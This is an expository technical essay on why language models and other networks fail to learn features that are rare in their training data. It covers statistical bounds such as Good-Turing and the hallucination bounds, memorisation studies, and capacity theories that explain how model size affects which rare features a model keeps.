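# Learning features that are rare in the training data, and what model size can do about it

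## What makes a feature rare, and what can stop a model learning it

Neural networks learn from examples that cover the world unevenly. In a language model's training text, the word "the" appears in nearly every sentence, while a particular village, by-law or hereditary disease appears a handful of times in trillions of words, if at all. Small models tend to learn the common material and miss much of the rest. Larger models trained on the same text miss less, which is a little odd, because they had no extra examples to learn from. What did the smaller models lack, and how much of it can extra size supply?

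Here, a feature is a regularity in the data that a model can represent and use to make predictions. The link between one person's name and birth date is a feature, and so is the ordering of numbers by size. A task may need one feature or many.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The entries in the new list are the layer's units, or neurons, and the number of units is the layer's width. "Size" usually means the number of parameters, and widening the layers is a common way to increase it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models ranging from 64 units wide, with 7 million parameters, to 4,096 units wide, with 4.7 billion.

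Training uses a measure of error called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by giving every candidate a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of examples, the computer calculates how the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. These slopes together are the gradient. The computer then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. A rare example affects the update only when it is in the batch, and even then its effect is averaged with those of the other examples. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the expected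 update from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs. Steps without the rare example still move the parameters, including those that the example had just adjusted.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model trains on a mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Developers choose the proportions, and each dataset's share of the training tokens is its mixing ratio. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the mixture that makes up one language model's 23.8 trillion training tokens. Code is about 27% of the distinct text in the collection but 35% of the training tokens, because the model passes over it 2.3 times on average. Multilingual web pages are 12% of the distinct text but 5% of the training tokens. Developers therefore partly decide how rare something is in training. An exposure is one occasion on which the model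 trains on a given fact or example, and it may well be a repeat of text the model has already seen.

### Share, count and gap

People use "rare" for three quantities that are easy to confuse. The share, $f$, is the fraction of training observations in which a feature appears. The count, $n$, is the number of those observations, so $n = fD$ for a training set of $D$ observations. The gap, $G$, is the number of training steps between two batches that contain the feature. If the observations are shuffled into batches of $B$, a rare feature appears in a given batch with probability of about $fB$, and the average gap is about $1/(fB)$ steps.

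Some arithmetic, with batches of 1,000:

| Observations in training | Share | Count | Average gap | Whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | 100 | about 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 100 million | about 10 steps | 1 billion steps |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 100 | about 10 million steps | 1 billion steps |

If a feature makes up a fixed share of the corpus, a corpus a million times larger contains a million times more examples of it, and they appear just as often during training. But if the feature has a fixed count of 100 examples, the larger corpus puts ten million steps between them. A claim that models fail on "rare" features therefore means little unless we know which of these columns it refers to.

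The gap can also change while share and count stay the same. Huang and colleagues changed it by withholding a rare task for a set number of steps and then presenting the missed examples together. Batch size also affects the gap. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on batches of 4 million tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model on batches of 8 million. A feature that occurs once in 40 million tokens appears about every ten steps for the smaller model and every five for the larger. A comparison between released models of different sizes may therefore reflect different gaps as well as different sizes.

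Rarity also depends on whether the share is measured for a whole dataset or for a single item in it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people. In some of their runs, the biographies made up 20% of the mix, but each person's biography made up only about six ten-millionths of the training tokens. The model has to learn each person's birth date separately, so the share per person is the relevant one.

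### Why most things are rare

Most distinct items in a corpus are rare. In almost all languages, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) gives the law in its simplest form, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If this held exactly for a million distinct items, the most common item would make up about 7% of all occurrences, and fewer than 700 items would each have a share above 0.01%. Those items would account for about half of all occurrences, and the other 999,300 or so would share the rest. Real text is similar. In the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, about half of the 50,000 distinct words occur exactly once.

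The frequency of names varies in the same way. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that "China" appears 441 million times in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times. "Luxembourg" is 65 times rarer as a share of the corpus, but 6.8 million mentions is not a small count. Badhe and colleagues list subjects that are rarer still: languages with little written material online, the procedural rules of lower courts, uncommon diseases, and the history of places whose archives were digitised late.

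Whole sources can also be rare, including those richest in facts. Gu and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens. In the newer Olmo 3 mixture, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%, which is still 2.5 billion tokens.

Collecting more text does not eliminate the tail of rare items. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that, in power-law data, a larger sample keeps bringing in new items that occur only once. But the items already in the sample occur more times. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models handle rare words, found that models of the same size understood such words better after training on 100 million words than on 10 million. If the extra text was of the same kind, each rare word's count rose roughly tenfold while its share of the text stayed about the same. The improvement would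 then be partly due to the higher count, at least at that scale.

### Three obstacles

The simplest reason a model fails to learn a rare feature is that it has too few examples. A dozen examples may fit several different rules equally well, and then a learner can pick the right one only by luck or prior knowledge (statistical theory makes this limit exact). Enlarging the model without changing the data adds no information about the feature, so we can firmly predict that size will not help when the examples, together with everything else in the data, do not determine the right rule. Size may help in other cases. Huang and colleagues cite a line of work in which larger models need fewer examples to reach the same loss, perhaps because they apply more of what they have already learned elsewhere to each example.

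A model may instead have plenty of examples but too little capacity. Capacity is the amount of information about the data that a model can store, and it grows with the number of parameters. Gu and colleagues compare a well-trained model to someone packing a knapsack, because it uses each unit of capacity where it reduces the average loss most. Learning a feature that appears in one observation in ten thousand can reduce the loss only on that observation, so more common features tend to be learned first, though the order also depends on how much each feature reduces the loss when it appears. A feature's priority therefore depends on its share of the data rather than its number of examples. Ten times more data with the same share provides ten times more examples but no more capacity. Enlarging the model without changing the data should help, possibly quite suddenly, once there is capacity left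 over after the common features.

The remaining obstacle is that the model forgets a rare feature between the examples that contain it. Each of these examples moves some parameters in a useful direction, but the next $G$ steps train on other material and move the same parameters for other purposes, so little of the progress remains when the feature next appears. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget loop". How much the model forgets depends on the length of the gap and on how strongly the common material still changes the parameters. Size should help here too, but for a different reason. A large model can fit the common material so closely that little error is left to correct, so the updates that would have overwritten the rare feature become small.

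So if a larger model learns a rare feature better, the reason could be that it has more capacity or that it forgets less. Changing the spacing between the rare examples, while keeping the model, their share of the data and their number fixed, can distinguish the two. If forgetting is the problem, bunching the examples together or spreading them out should change the result. If the only problem is that a fully trained model has no room for the feature, spacing should make no lasting difference. If a larger model does no better, there may be too few examples, or the model may still be too small.

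Many experiments that look decisive change several quantities at once. Chan and colleagues trained a 163-million-parameter model on 1.1 billion tokens of web text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data, the model never learned to compare countries and ended up choosing one by its position in the question. At 0.1%, it learned the comparison. This is good evidence of a threshold, but because the total amount of data was fixed, raising the share tenfold also raised the number of these sentences tenfold and cut the gap between them to about a tenth. The result therefore cannot show which of these changes mattered.

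The label "statistical bottleneck" can mislead in the same way, because it suggests a shortage of examples. Huang and colleagues use it in describing an experiment with 32 artificial tasks, where a model has to learn one that makes up 0.25% of observations. The runs had 100,000 steps with 1,024 observations in each batch, so each run included about 256,000 examples of the task, or two or three in an average batch. The narrow models' failure is therefore not due to a low count in the sense used here, and long gaps between examples are unlikely to be the cause either.

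### Rules, instances, and solutions that training misses

How many examples count as few depends on what the model has to learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) uses Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. It is an arbitrary fact that *The Shining* came out in 1977. Nothing else implies it, so a model has to see it. It is a systematic fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, and a model that has learned how decimals work can get this right without having seen that pair. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only from exposures to that fact, but every instance of a rule is an example of the rule, so a rule can be fairly common even when each of its instances is rare.

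A model can also appear to have learned a rule when it has only memorised the instances. Researchers check for this by holding some instances out of training. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, 100 unrelated words have a hidden order, and the model must say whether one word comes before another. There are 10,000 pairs, and the model trains on half of them. Good answers on the other half mean that it has found the order rather than just memorised pairs. Gu and colleagues drew the details in their biographies at random for each person, so there is no rule to find and this test doesn't apply.

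Storing a rule also takes less capacity than memorising instances. Storing 5,000 unrelated yes-or-no answers takes 5,000 bits, whereas an ordering of 100 words takes about 525 bits and determines the answer for every pair. But the model may first need to hold many instances at once to find the rule. Huang and colleagues argue that for rare tasks, memorisation is a step towards learning the rule, which is one reason forgetting could do so much damage.

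A model may also be able to represent a solution that training doesn't find. Even the small models in Huang and colleagues' experiments could learn each of the artificial tasks, but they failed on some when trained on the whole mixture. This can happen in two ways. First, any parameter setting that served the rare task might raise the loss on the common tasks by more than it lowered the loss on the rare one. The setting with the lowest total loss then leaves out the rare task, so the optimizer hasn't failed and longer training on the same mixture won't help. Second, some setting might have served every task at a lower total loss, but training didn't reach it, because it was too short or because the model kept losing what it had learned about the rare feature. Both produce a small model that does well in general and badly on the rare task, so its performance doesn't show which happened. Developers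 can often teach such a model the task afterwards, with extra training aimed at it. This proves that the model can represent a solution, but not that it could have done so alongside everything else it had to learn.

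## Statistical theory: what few examples can teach any learner

A learner has to see an arbitrary fact to learn it, so it matters how likely the training data are to omit that fact. If a feature has share $f$, each observation lacks it with probability $1-f$, and a training set of $D$ independent observations lacks it entirely with probability $(1-f)^D$. For small $f$ this is very nearly $e^{-fD}$, where $fD$ is the expected count. A feature with an expected count of 1 is missing from 37% of training sets, one with an expected count of 3 from 5%, and one with an expected count of 10 from about one in 22,000.

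Assuming that examples are independent is optimistic for text. If a village is mentioned ten times in one local history and nowhere else, a corpus without that book has nothing on the village. The chance of missing the village is therefore higher than the formula gives for its share of all text.

### Estimating what the data left out

Statisticians can use a sample to estimate the total share of all the features it missed, which they call the missing mass, but not the share of any one of them. The estimate is the number of features that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by $D$. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

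To see why this works, take a feature with share $f_i$. On average it adds $f_i(1-f_i)^D$ to the missing mass, which is its share times the chance that it is absent. The chance that it appears exactly once is $D f_i(1-f_i)^{D-1}$, which becomes $f_i(1-f_i)^{D-1}$ when divided by $D$. The two expressions are almost equal for a rare feature and both close to zero for a common one, so their sums over all features are nearly equal.

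The Brown Corpus contains about a million words of text, and about 25,000 distinct words occur in it only once. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore that about 2.5% of the words in a further sample of the same kind would be new.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used this estimate to bound how often a language model must state falsehoods. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question (such as someone's birthday) has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of every other answer. The training data contain only correct answers and the occasional "I don't know". Then any algorithm that learns from $D$ training examples has, with probability of at least 99%,

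$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35+6\ln D}{\sqrt{D}} - \delta .$$

Here $s$ is the fraction of training examples whose question gets a real answer exactly once in the data. $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for bad luck in sampling, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Suppose that $s$ is 20%. With 100 million examples, the second and third terms together subtract about 2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts almost 12 points, so the bound is much weaker. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most about $s$, so the bound cannot be improved much for large $D$.

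It is easy to misread this as a claim that models fail on facts they have seen once. A model could store every one of those facts perfectly and the bound would still hold. The facts seen once serve as a gauge of how many facts the data left out, and those are the ones on which the model has to guess. (Whether a model does store a fact after one exposure is a question for experiment.)

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above $1/E$ and how often those answers occur in the distribution behind the training data. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling those probabilities up or down together would lower the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors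 are inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining. A developer can train a model to stop guessing, which removes the false answers but doesn't teach the model the facts it lacks. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound, without questions or abstentions.

The bound holds for any algorithm and does not depend on the number of parameters. Model size could matter only through $\delta$, if a model were too limited to make even that simple adjustment to its probabilities.

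### A hundred cases in a million

*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) shows how precisely a learner can estimate a rare feature once it has some examples, for one of the simplest models in statistics. Logistic regression predicts whether an event, such as a car accident, happens from a list of inputs $x$. It sets the logarithm of the odds to $\alpha + x\cdot\beta$, where $\alpha$ sets how common the event is overall and $\beta$ sets how much each input changes the odds. We write $\theta$ for all these parameters together and $\hat\theta$ for their standard estimate.

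Wang let the dataset grow so that the count $n$ of events rises without limit while their share falls towards zero. Under mild conditions on the inputs,

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{a normal distribution with mean } 0 \text{ and variance } V .$$

The matrix $V$ depends on the inputs and on $\beta$ but not on $D$, so the typical error is a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a fixed event rate, textbook theory gives an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{D}$.

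If a dataset has 100 accidents among a million trips, the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, rather than $1/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.001. Another 300 accidents would halve the error, but another nine million trips without an accident would barely change it. This is because a million ordinary trips already show almost exactly what ordinary trips look like, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the accidents.

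Most of the common cases are therefore dispensable. Wang proved that an analyst can keep all the rare cases, discard most of the common ones and correct for the omission without losing precision in the limit, as long as the remaining common cases still far outnumber the rare ones. In the simplest case, where the inputs have no effect, keeping 10,000 ordinary trips alongside the 100 accidents raises the variance by about 1%, while keeping only 100 ordinary trips doubles it. Copying the rare cases is no substitute for finding more of them, and in Wang's analysis it can make the estimate worse. So repeating an old example should not count as adding a new one in terms of information, though repetition may still help a network train.

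Wang's rate has no term for model size either. Size does affect $V$, which has a row for every parameter, but if a model already has the right form, extra parameters can make the estimates of the others less precise and never more precise. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extended the result to smooth nonlinear models, including neural networks, provided that the data determine every parameter. Large networks usually break that condition because many different parameter settings compute the same function, so the result is not proven for them and serves only as a guide.

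### When common data can stand in for rare examples

Logistic regression assumes that the rule connecting inputs to labels has a particular form. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) assumes much less. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and each label is one of two classes. The training data contain $n_{\text{maj}}$ examples from a majority group and $n_{\min}$ from a minority group. The groups have different inputs but share the same rule, and the learner may assume only that the probability of a label changes gradually with the input. The test draws equally from the two groups.

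The bound concerns excess risk, the error rate of the trained classifier minus that of the best possible classifier. Whatever learning algorithm someone chooses, there is some problem of this kind on which its expected excess risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{200\,\bigl(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\bigr)^{1/3}} .$$

The overlap $\tau$ measures how much the inputs of the two groups coincide. It is 1 if they have the same distribution and 0 if no input could come from both. At $\tau=0$ the term with $n_{\text{maj}}$ vanishes, leaving only the minority count. For example, if all majority inputs lie below 0.5 and all minority inputs lie above it, even infinitely many majority examples give almost no information about the correct labels above 0.5.

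For the same 100 rare examples in a million, the bound gives:

| Overlap $\tau$ | Quantity in the bracket | Excess risk is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.085% |
| 0.0001 | 300 | 0.075% |
| 0.01 | about 10,200 | 0.023% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

These percentages are tiny because the constant 1/200 is very cautious, so they should not be taken as forecasts. The rate is more informative. Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes eight times as many useful examples, and with no overlap they must all come from the minority. Majority examples start to matter once $\tau$ is around $n_{\min}/n_{\text{maj}}$, here one in 10,000. However, a falling lower bound doesn't prove that any algorithm does better. The algorithm that Chatterji and colleagues analysed discards surplus majority examples, and its guarantee depends on $n_{\min}$ alone at every level of overlap.

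If the rare thing is itself one of the two classes, the overlap term disappears and the bound becomes $1/(600\,n_{\min}^{1/3})$. Even a learner that knew everything about cats would need to know how likely a dog is to look like a given picture in order to classify it.

Chatterji and colleagues tested this with small convolutional networks (a standard design for images), starting from 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. This is one small dataset, but the networks behaved as the worst-case theory predicts.

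The bound covers every algorithm, including one that trains an enormous network, so a larger model cannot beat it on the worst problem. But real problems may not be the worst ones, and a learner can do better if the common data are informative about the rare cases, either because the inputs overlap or because the two share structure the learner can exploit. The benchmark results that Chatterji and colleagues collected give a hint of this. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, discarding the surplus majority data lowers accuracy on the worst group by about 1 point. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, it lowers that accuracy by 9 points, so the surplus data presumably helped there.

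Grammar offers a clearer case. English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", with a singular article in front of a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 instances of this construction in a training corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained small language models on the corpus and tested them on instances it did not contain. In about 70% of the tests, the models scored the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days".

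Misra and Mahowald then deleted all the instances they had detected and trained new models. Accuracy fell only to 47%. That is far above chance, which they put at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as separate coin tosses. It is also far above the 20% that a model would get by ranking the five versions at random. Instances the search had missed did not explain the result. When they simulated an imperfect search by leaving 300 instances of a scrambled word order in the training text, the models' scores hardly changed.

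The models seem to have learned the construction partly from related phrases. The corpus has some 63,000 phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". They are about 26 times as common as the target construction. When Misra and Mahowald removed these phrases as well as the construction itself, the models gave the construction a markedly lower probability. Removing a larger amount of random text instead had a much smaller effect. Models trained on a scrambled version of the construction ("five beautiful a days"), which has few similar phrases in English, scored 37% on it, lower than other models scored on the real construction without ever seeing it.

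This is consistent with the bound from Chatterji and colleagues, which assumes only that the rule is gradual, because English grammar has much more structure than that. But it does change what counts as an example. The filtered corpus contained no instances of the construction, yet it gave the models tens of thousands of sentences that were relevant to it. Model size could also matter if larger models are better at finding such connections. Misra and Mahowald's comparison with bigger models doesn't settle this, because GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, which scored 78% and 83%, had also trained on far more text.

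### Is it worth memorising a single example?

Suppose now that a learner has seen a rare case exactly once and has nothing related to learn from. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that the learner often has to fit that case, though a traditional statistician might advise against fitting it, since it could be a fluke or a labelling error. He defines a model as having memorised an example's label if it gets the label right after training on that example but would probably have got it wrong had the example been left out.

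Feldman treats each class as a long-tailed mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. When a training example is the only one from its subpopulation, the learner cannot tell how common that subpopulation is. It may be so rare that fitting the example won't help on future data, or it may have a share of around $1/D$, in which case fitting the example will probably help with the rest of the subpopulation. A learner that ignores all such examples therefore loses the useful ones too.

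He made this precise for data with correct labels. If $\bar f_1$ is the average share of an item that has appeared exactly once, then

$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \bar f_1 \times (\text{one-off examples not fitted}) .$$

His worked case has 50,000 possible items, ten equally common classes and 50,000 training examples. The item frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are items that appear only once, and $\bar f_1$ is about $0.47/D$. A learner that guesses the classes of these items gets nine in ten wrong, which adds $0.47 \times 17\% \times 0.9$, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, which follows from the Good-Turing estimate that 17% of future items are new, since a guess at their class is wrong nine times in ten.

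Limited capacity would do harm here, because Feldman's result implies that anything that stops a model from fitting one-off examples, including heavy compression, reduces accuracy, mostly on the rarest groups. As evidence he cites differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example on the model. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, Papernot and colleagues reached 82.7% accuracy with such training and 92.8% without it. Private training also adds noise, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the effect more directly. They removed memorised images from standard datasets and found that accuracy dropped significantly. They also found many pairs of odd-looking images in which removing the one in the training set made the model fail on the one in the test set. Later theorists reached similar conclusions using information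 theory, but a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that memorisation had the opposite effect. They trained networks to tell from CelebA photographs whether a person is blond. Most of the blond people in the dataset are women, and blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. To compensate, the researchers gave each combination of sex and hair colour the same total weight in the loss. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. Much wider networks fitted every training image and did better on average, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. A second dataset, Waterbirds, in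 which land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water, showed the same pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best large model had one of 42.4%.

A larger network can do worse, even though it could represent everything the small one did, because it can memorise the blond men. The small network cannot, and the weighting increases the penalty for errors on them, so it has to use the hair. The large network can instead use sex as a shortcut, which works for most images, and memorise the exceptions. In a simplified linear model, Sagawa and colleagues showed that the weights needed for this strategy grow with the number of minority examples. If the genuine cue is noisy, a model that relies on it must memorise some fraction of all the examples, so it needs weights that grow with the whole dataset. Gradient descent tends towards the solution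 with the smallest weights, so it favours the shortcut when the minority is small and the misleading cue is cleaner than the genuine one. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in simulation, or removed the misleading cue, larger models did best on the worst group too.

There were enough blond men in the training data to learn from. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded images from the larger groups until all the groups were equal in size, which left 3.4% of the data, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. The number of blond men stayed the same, but their share rose from under 1% to a quarter.

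Feldman's and Sagawa's cases differ in what the learner could have learned instead of memorising. In Feldman's model, nothing else in the data predicts the label, so memorising does not keep the learner from finding a more general rule, and what it memorises carries over to similar cases. In the CelebA task, the network could have learned a rule about hair that covers everybody, but memorising removed the pressure to learn it. The network presumably memorised some accidental detail of each photograph, which does not help it classify other blond men.

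*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolated this mechanism in a small artificial task with a genuine cue and a misleading one that was easier to learn and agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the inputs contained nothing else, the model first relied on the misleading cue, then switched to the genuine one because of the exceptions. When each input also carried its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Its training loss reached zero, which left no signal to learn more, and it failed on new exceptions. So a misleading cue alone need not stop a model from learning the genuine one, at least when training runs long enough. In another of the paper's tasks the noise was weaker, and the model learned the true function while memorising only the errors in the labels, which did no harm. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence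 of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports something similar inside larger networks, where a small set of neurons is critical for accuracy on minority training examples and has little effect on the majority.

Later experiments don't support a general rule that larger models are worse for rare groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models of many sizes without reweighting the groups, and found that extra size never hurt the worst group. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Sagawa and colleagues had found that without reweighting even small models do badly on the minority, which leaves less room for a larger model to do worse. Size made no difference for networks that started from random parameters, but it helped pretrained networks on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, going from an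 18-layer network to a 152-layer one cut the worst-group error by about 18%.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, also found that larger pretrained models generally do better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. When the rarer class was shown more often or given more weight, accuracy on the worst group could rise at first and then collapse in long training runs. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples, which the model saw repeatedly. Pretraining may help because related common data can stand in for rare examples, since a network that already recognises birds has less need of the background. But neither study measured how much the pretraining data had in common with the rare cases, so this explanation remains a guess.

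## Theory of capacity: which features a model of fixed size keeps

Theories of capacity assume that there are unlimited examples and that training finds the best possible parameters. Under these assumptions, a model lacks a feature only because it is too small. The theories predict which features a small model leaves out and how much larger it would have to be to keep them.

### An encoder with room for N features

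Huang and colleagues analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. Each observation belongs to one of several tasks, and task $k$ makes up a share $f_k$ of the observations. The input is a long list of random numbers, and the correct answer depends on certain weighted sums of them, which are the task's features. Feature $j$ of task $k$ has a strength $\lambda_{kj}$, the amount by which the task's squared error rises if the network ignores that feature.

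An encoder shared by all the tasks compresses the input into $N$ numbers. Each task has its own decoder, which computes the answer from those numbers. A label on each input identifies its task, so the network always uses the right decoder. If the tasks have more than $N$ features between them, the encoder has to leave some out.

A feature's utility is its share times its strength, $u_{kj} = f_k\lambda_{kj}$. Huang and colleagues proved that the encoder with the lowest average loss keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. To see why, let $c_{kj}$ be the fraction of a feature that survives the compression, from 0 to 1. With the best decoders, the average loss is

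$$L = \sum_{k,j} f_k\,\lambda_{kj}\,(1-c_{kj}) .$$

The features are orthogonal and the encoder outputs only $N$ numbers, so the fractions $c_{kj}$ add up to at most $N$. Choosing an encoder therefore amounts to dividing $N$ units among the features, with at most one unit for each. A unit lowers the loss by the utility of the feature that receives it, so giving one unit to each of the $N$ features with the highest utility minimizes the loss.

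Suppose that a common task makes up 99.75% of observations and its $j$th feature has strength $1/j^2$. A rare task makes up the other 0.25% and has a single feature of strength 1. The rare feature's utility is 0.0025. The common task's features have utility $0.9975/j^2$, which exceeds 0.0025 for the first 19. The rare feature therefore ranks twentieth, and its critical width is 20.

| Share of the rare task | Common features with higher utility | Critical width |
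|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 19 | 20 |
| 0.025% | 63 | 64 |
| 0.0025% | 199 | 200 |

This calculation does not depend on the number of examples. The best encoder also captures either all of the rare task or none of it. At width 19, it captures 97% of the common task and none of the rare one, even though swapping the nineteenth common feature for the rare one would raise the average loss by less than 0.02% of its starting value. At width 20, it captures the whole rare task.

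At least in this model, a network that lacks a worthwhile feature can still learn it. Huang and colleagues considered turning the encoder's least useful direction by an angle $\theta$ towards the rare feature, which changes the loss by $(u_{\text{least}} - u_{\text{rare}})\sin^2\theta$. Above the critical width, even a slight turn lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. Below it, every turn raises the loss, so a network that learns the rare feature will lose it again (the theory of training covers how quickly).

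If several tasks use the same feature, its utilities for those tasks add up. When the model already keeps a feature for common tasks, a rare task can use it without taking up extra capacity. This is one way common data could substitute for rare examples, as related phrases did for the "beautiful five days" construction.

### Testing the ranking

Huang and colleagues trained such networks at a range of widths on 32 tasks. Every task had feature strengths of $1/j^2$, and each task's share of the observations fell as a power of its rank. Wider networks learned rarer tasks, and both the boundary and the remaining loss followed the predictions. In the runs where the rarest task made up 0.25% of observations, the theorem gives a critical width of about 70 for that task's strongest feature.

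Even the rarest task had about 256,000 different examples, so these runs tested the effect of a task's share of the training data rather than the effect of having few examples. When the researchers extended training from 100,000 steps to a million, the loss on tasks not yet learned stayed close to that of a model that always predicts the average.

They also ran a cleaner version in which each of the 32 tasks had a single feature of equal strength. According to the theory, the $k$th most common task should then appear at width $k$. They tested 17 widths from 1 to 64, and the tasks appeared at the predicted widths, to within the gaps between the widths tested.

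Another variation separated a feature's utility from its task's share of the data. The most common task was now the simplest, with 2 features accounting for 90% of it, while the rarest was the most complex, with 12 features accounting for the same percentage. Share alone no longer predicted the order in which networks learned features. The rarest task's third feature was strong enough that networks learned it before some weaker features of more common tasks. Ranking the features by utility still predicted the loss.

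Gradient descent finds the predicted solution in a linear network that receives the task's label and whose features each take up exactly one unit. But a language model has to infer the task from the text, and some of its features surely take up more capacity than others.

### Facts in a knapsack

Gu and colleagues measured a model's capacity $M$ in bits instead of units, which lets them handle facts of different lengths. Earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li suggest that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, so $M$ is roughly proportional to model size.

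Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the training data consists of random facts and the rest is web text. If the model devotes $m$ bits to the facts, its average loss is

$$L = r\,F_{\text{facts}}(m) + (1-r)\,F_{\text{web}}(M-m),$$

where each $F$ is the lowest loss achievable on that kind of data with that many bits. The best model divides its capacity so as to minimise the sum.

Storing one bit of a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. If the fact has share $f$ in the whole mixture, that is an average saving of $f$ bits per observation. Every further bit saves the same amount until all the facts are in the model. Web text has diminishing returns. Gu and colleagues assume that its loss follows a power law, $F_{\text{web}}(M) = E + AM^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid. An extra bit then saves $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$ on each piece of web text. The first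 bit of a fact is worth storing only if

$$f \;>\; (1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)} .$$

The threshold share therefore falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. For one collection of web text, Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283. Doubling the capacity then lowers the threshold by a factor of 2.4, and a tenfold increase lowers it by a factor of 19. The law does not depend much on the exact value of $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ is usually small compared with 1. (In their pretraining experiments, the threshold fell with an exponent of about 1.15.)

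If all the facts are equally common, the best model stores none of them below a certain capacity $M_0$. Above $M_0$, every additional bit of capacity goes to facts, until the model stores them all at $M_0 + H$, where $H$ is the number of bits they contain. The number of facts stored rises linearly between those points, but the rise looks like a sudden jump when $H$ is small compared with $M_0$, because a model only slightly larger than $M_0$ can then store them all.

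The utility ranking leads to the same law. Suppose the $n$th most useful feature has utility $a\,n^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A network of width $N$ lacks all the features after the $N$th, and their utilities add up to about $(a/\alpha)N^{-\alpha}$. The loss is thus a power law with exponent $\alpha$, and the least useful feature the network keeps has utility $aN^{-(\alpha+1)}$. In both theories, the threshold equals the slope of the loss curve, which is how much the loss on the common material would fall per unit of added capacity. The table above shows the case $\alpha = 1$, where a task ten times rarer needs a network about three times wider.

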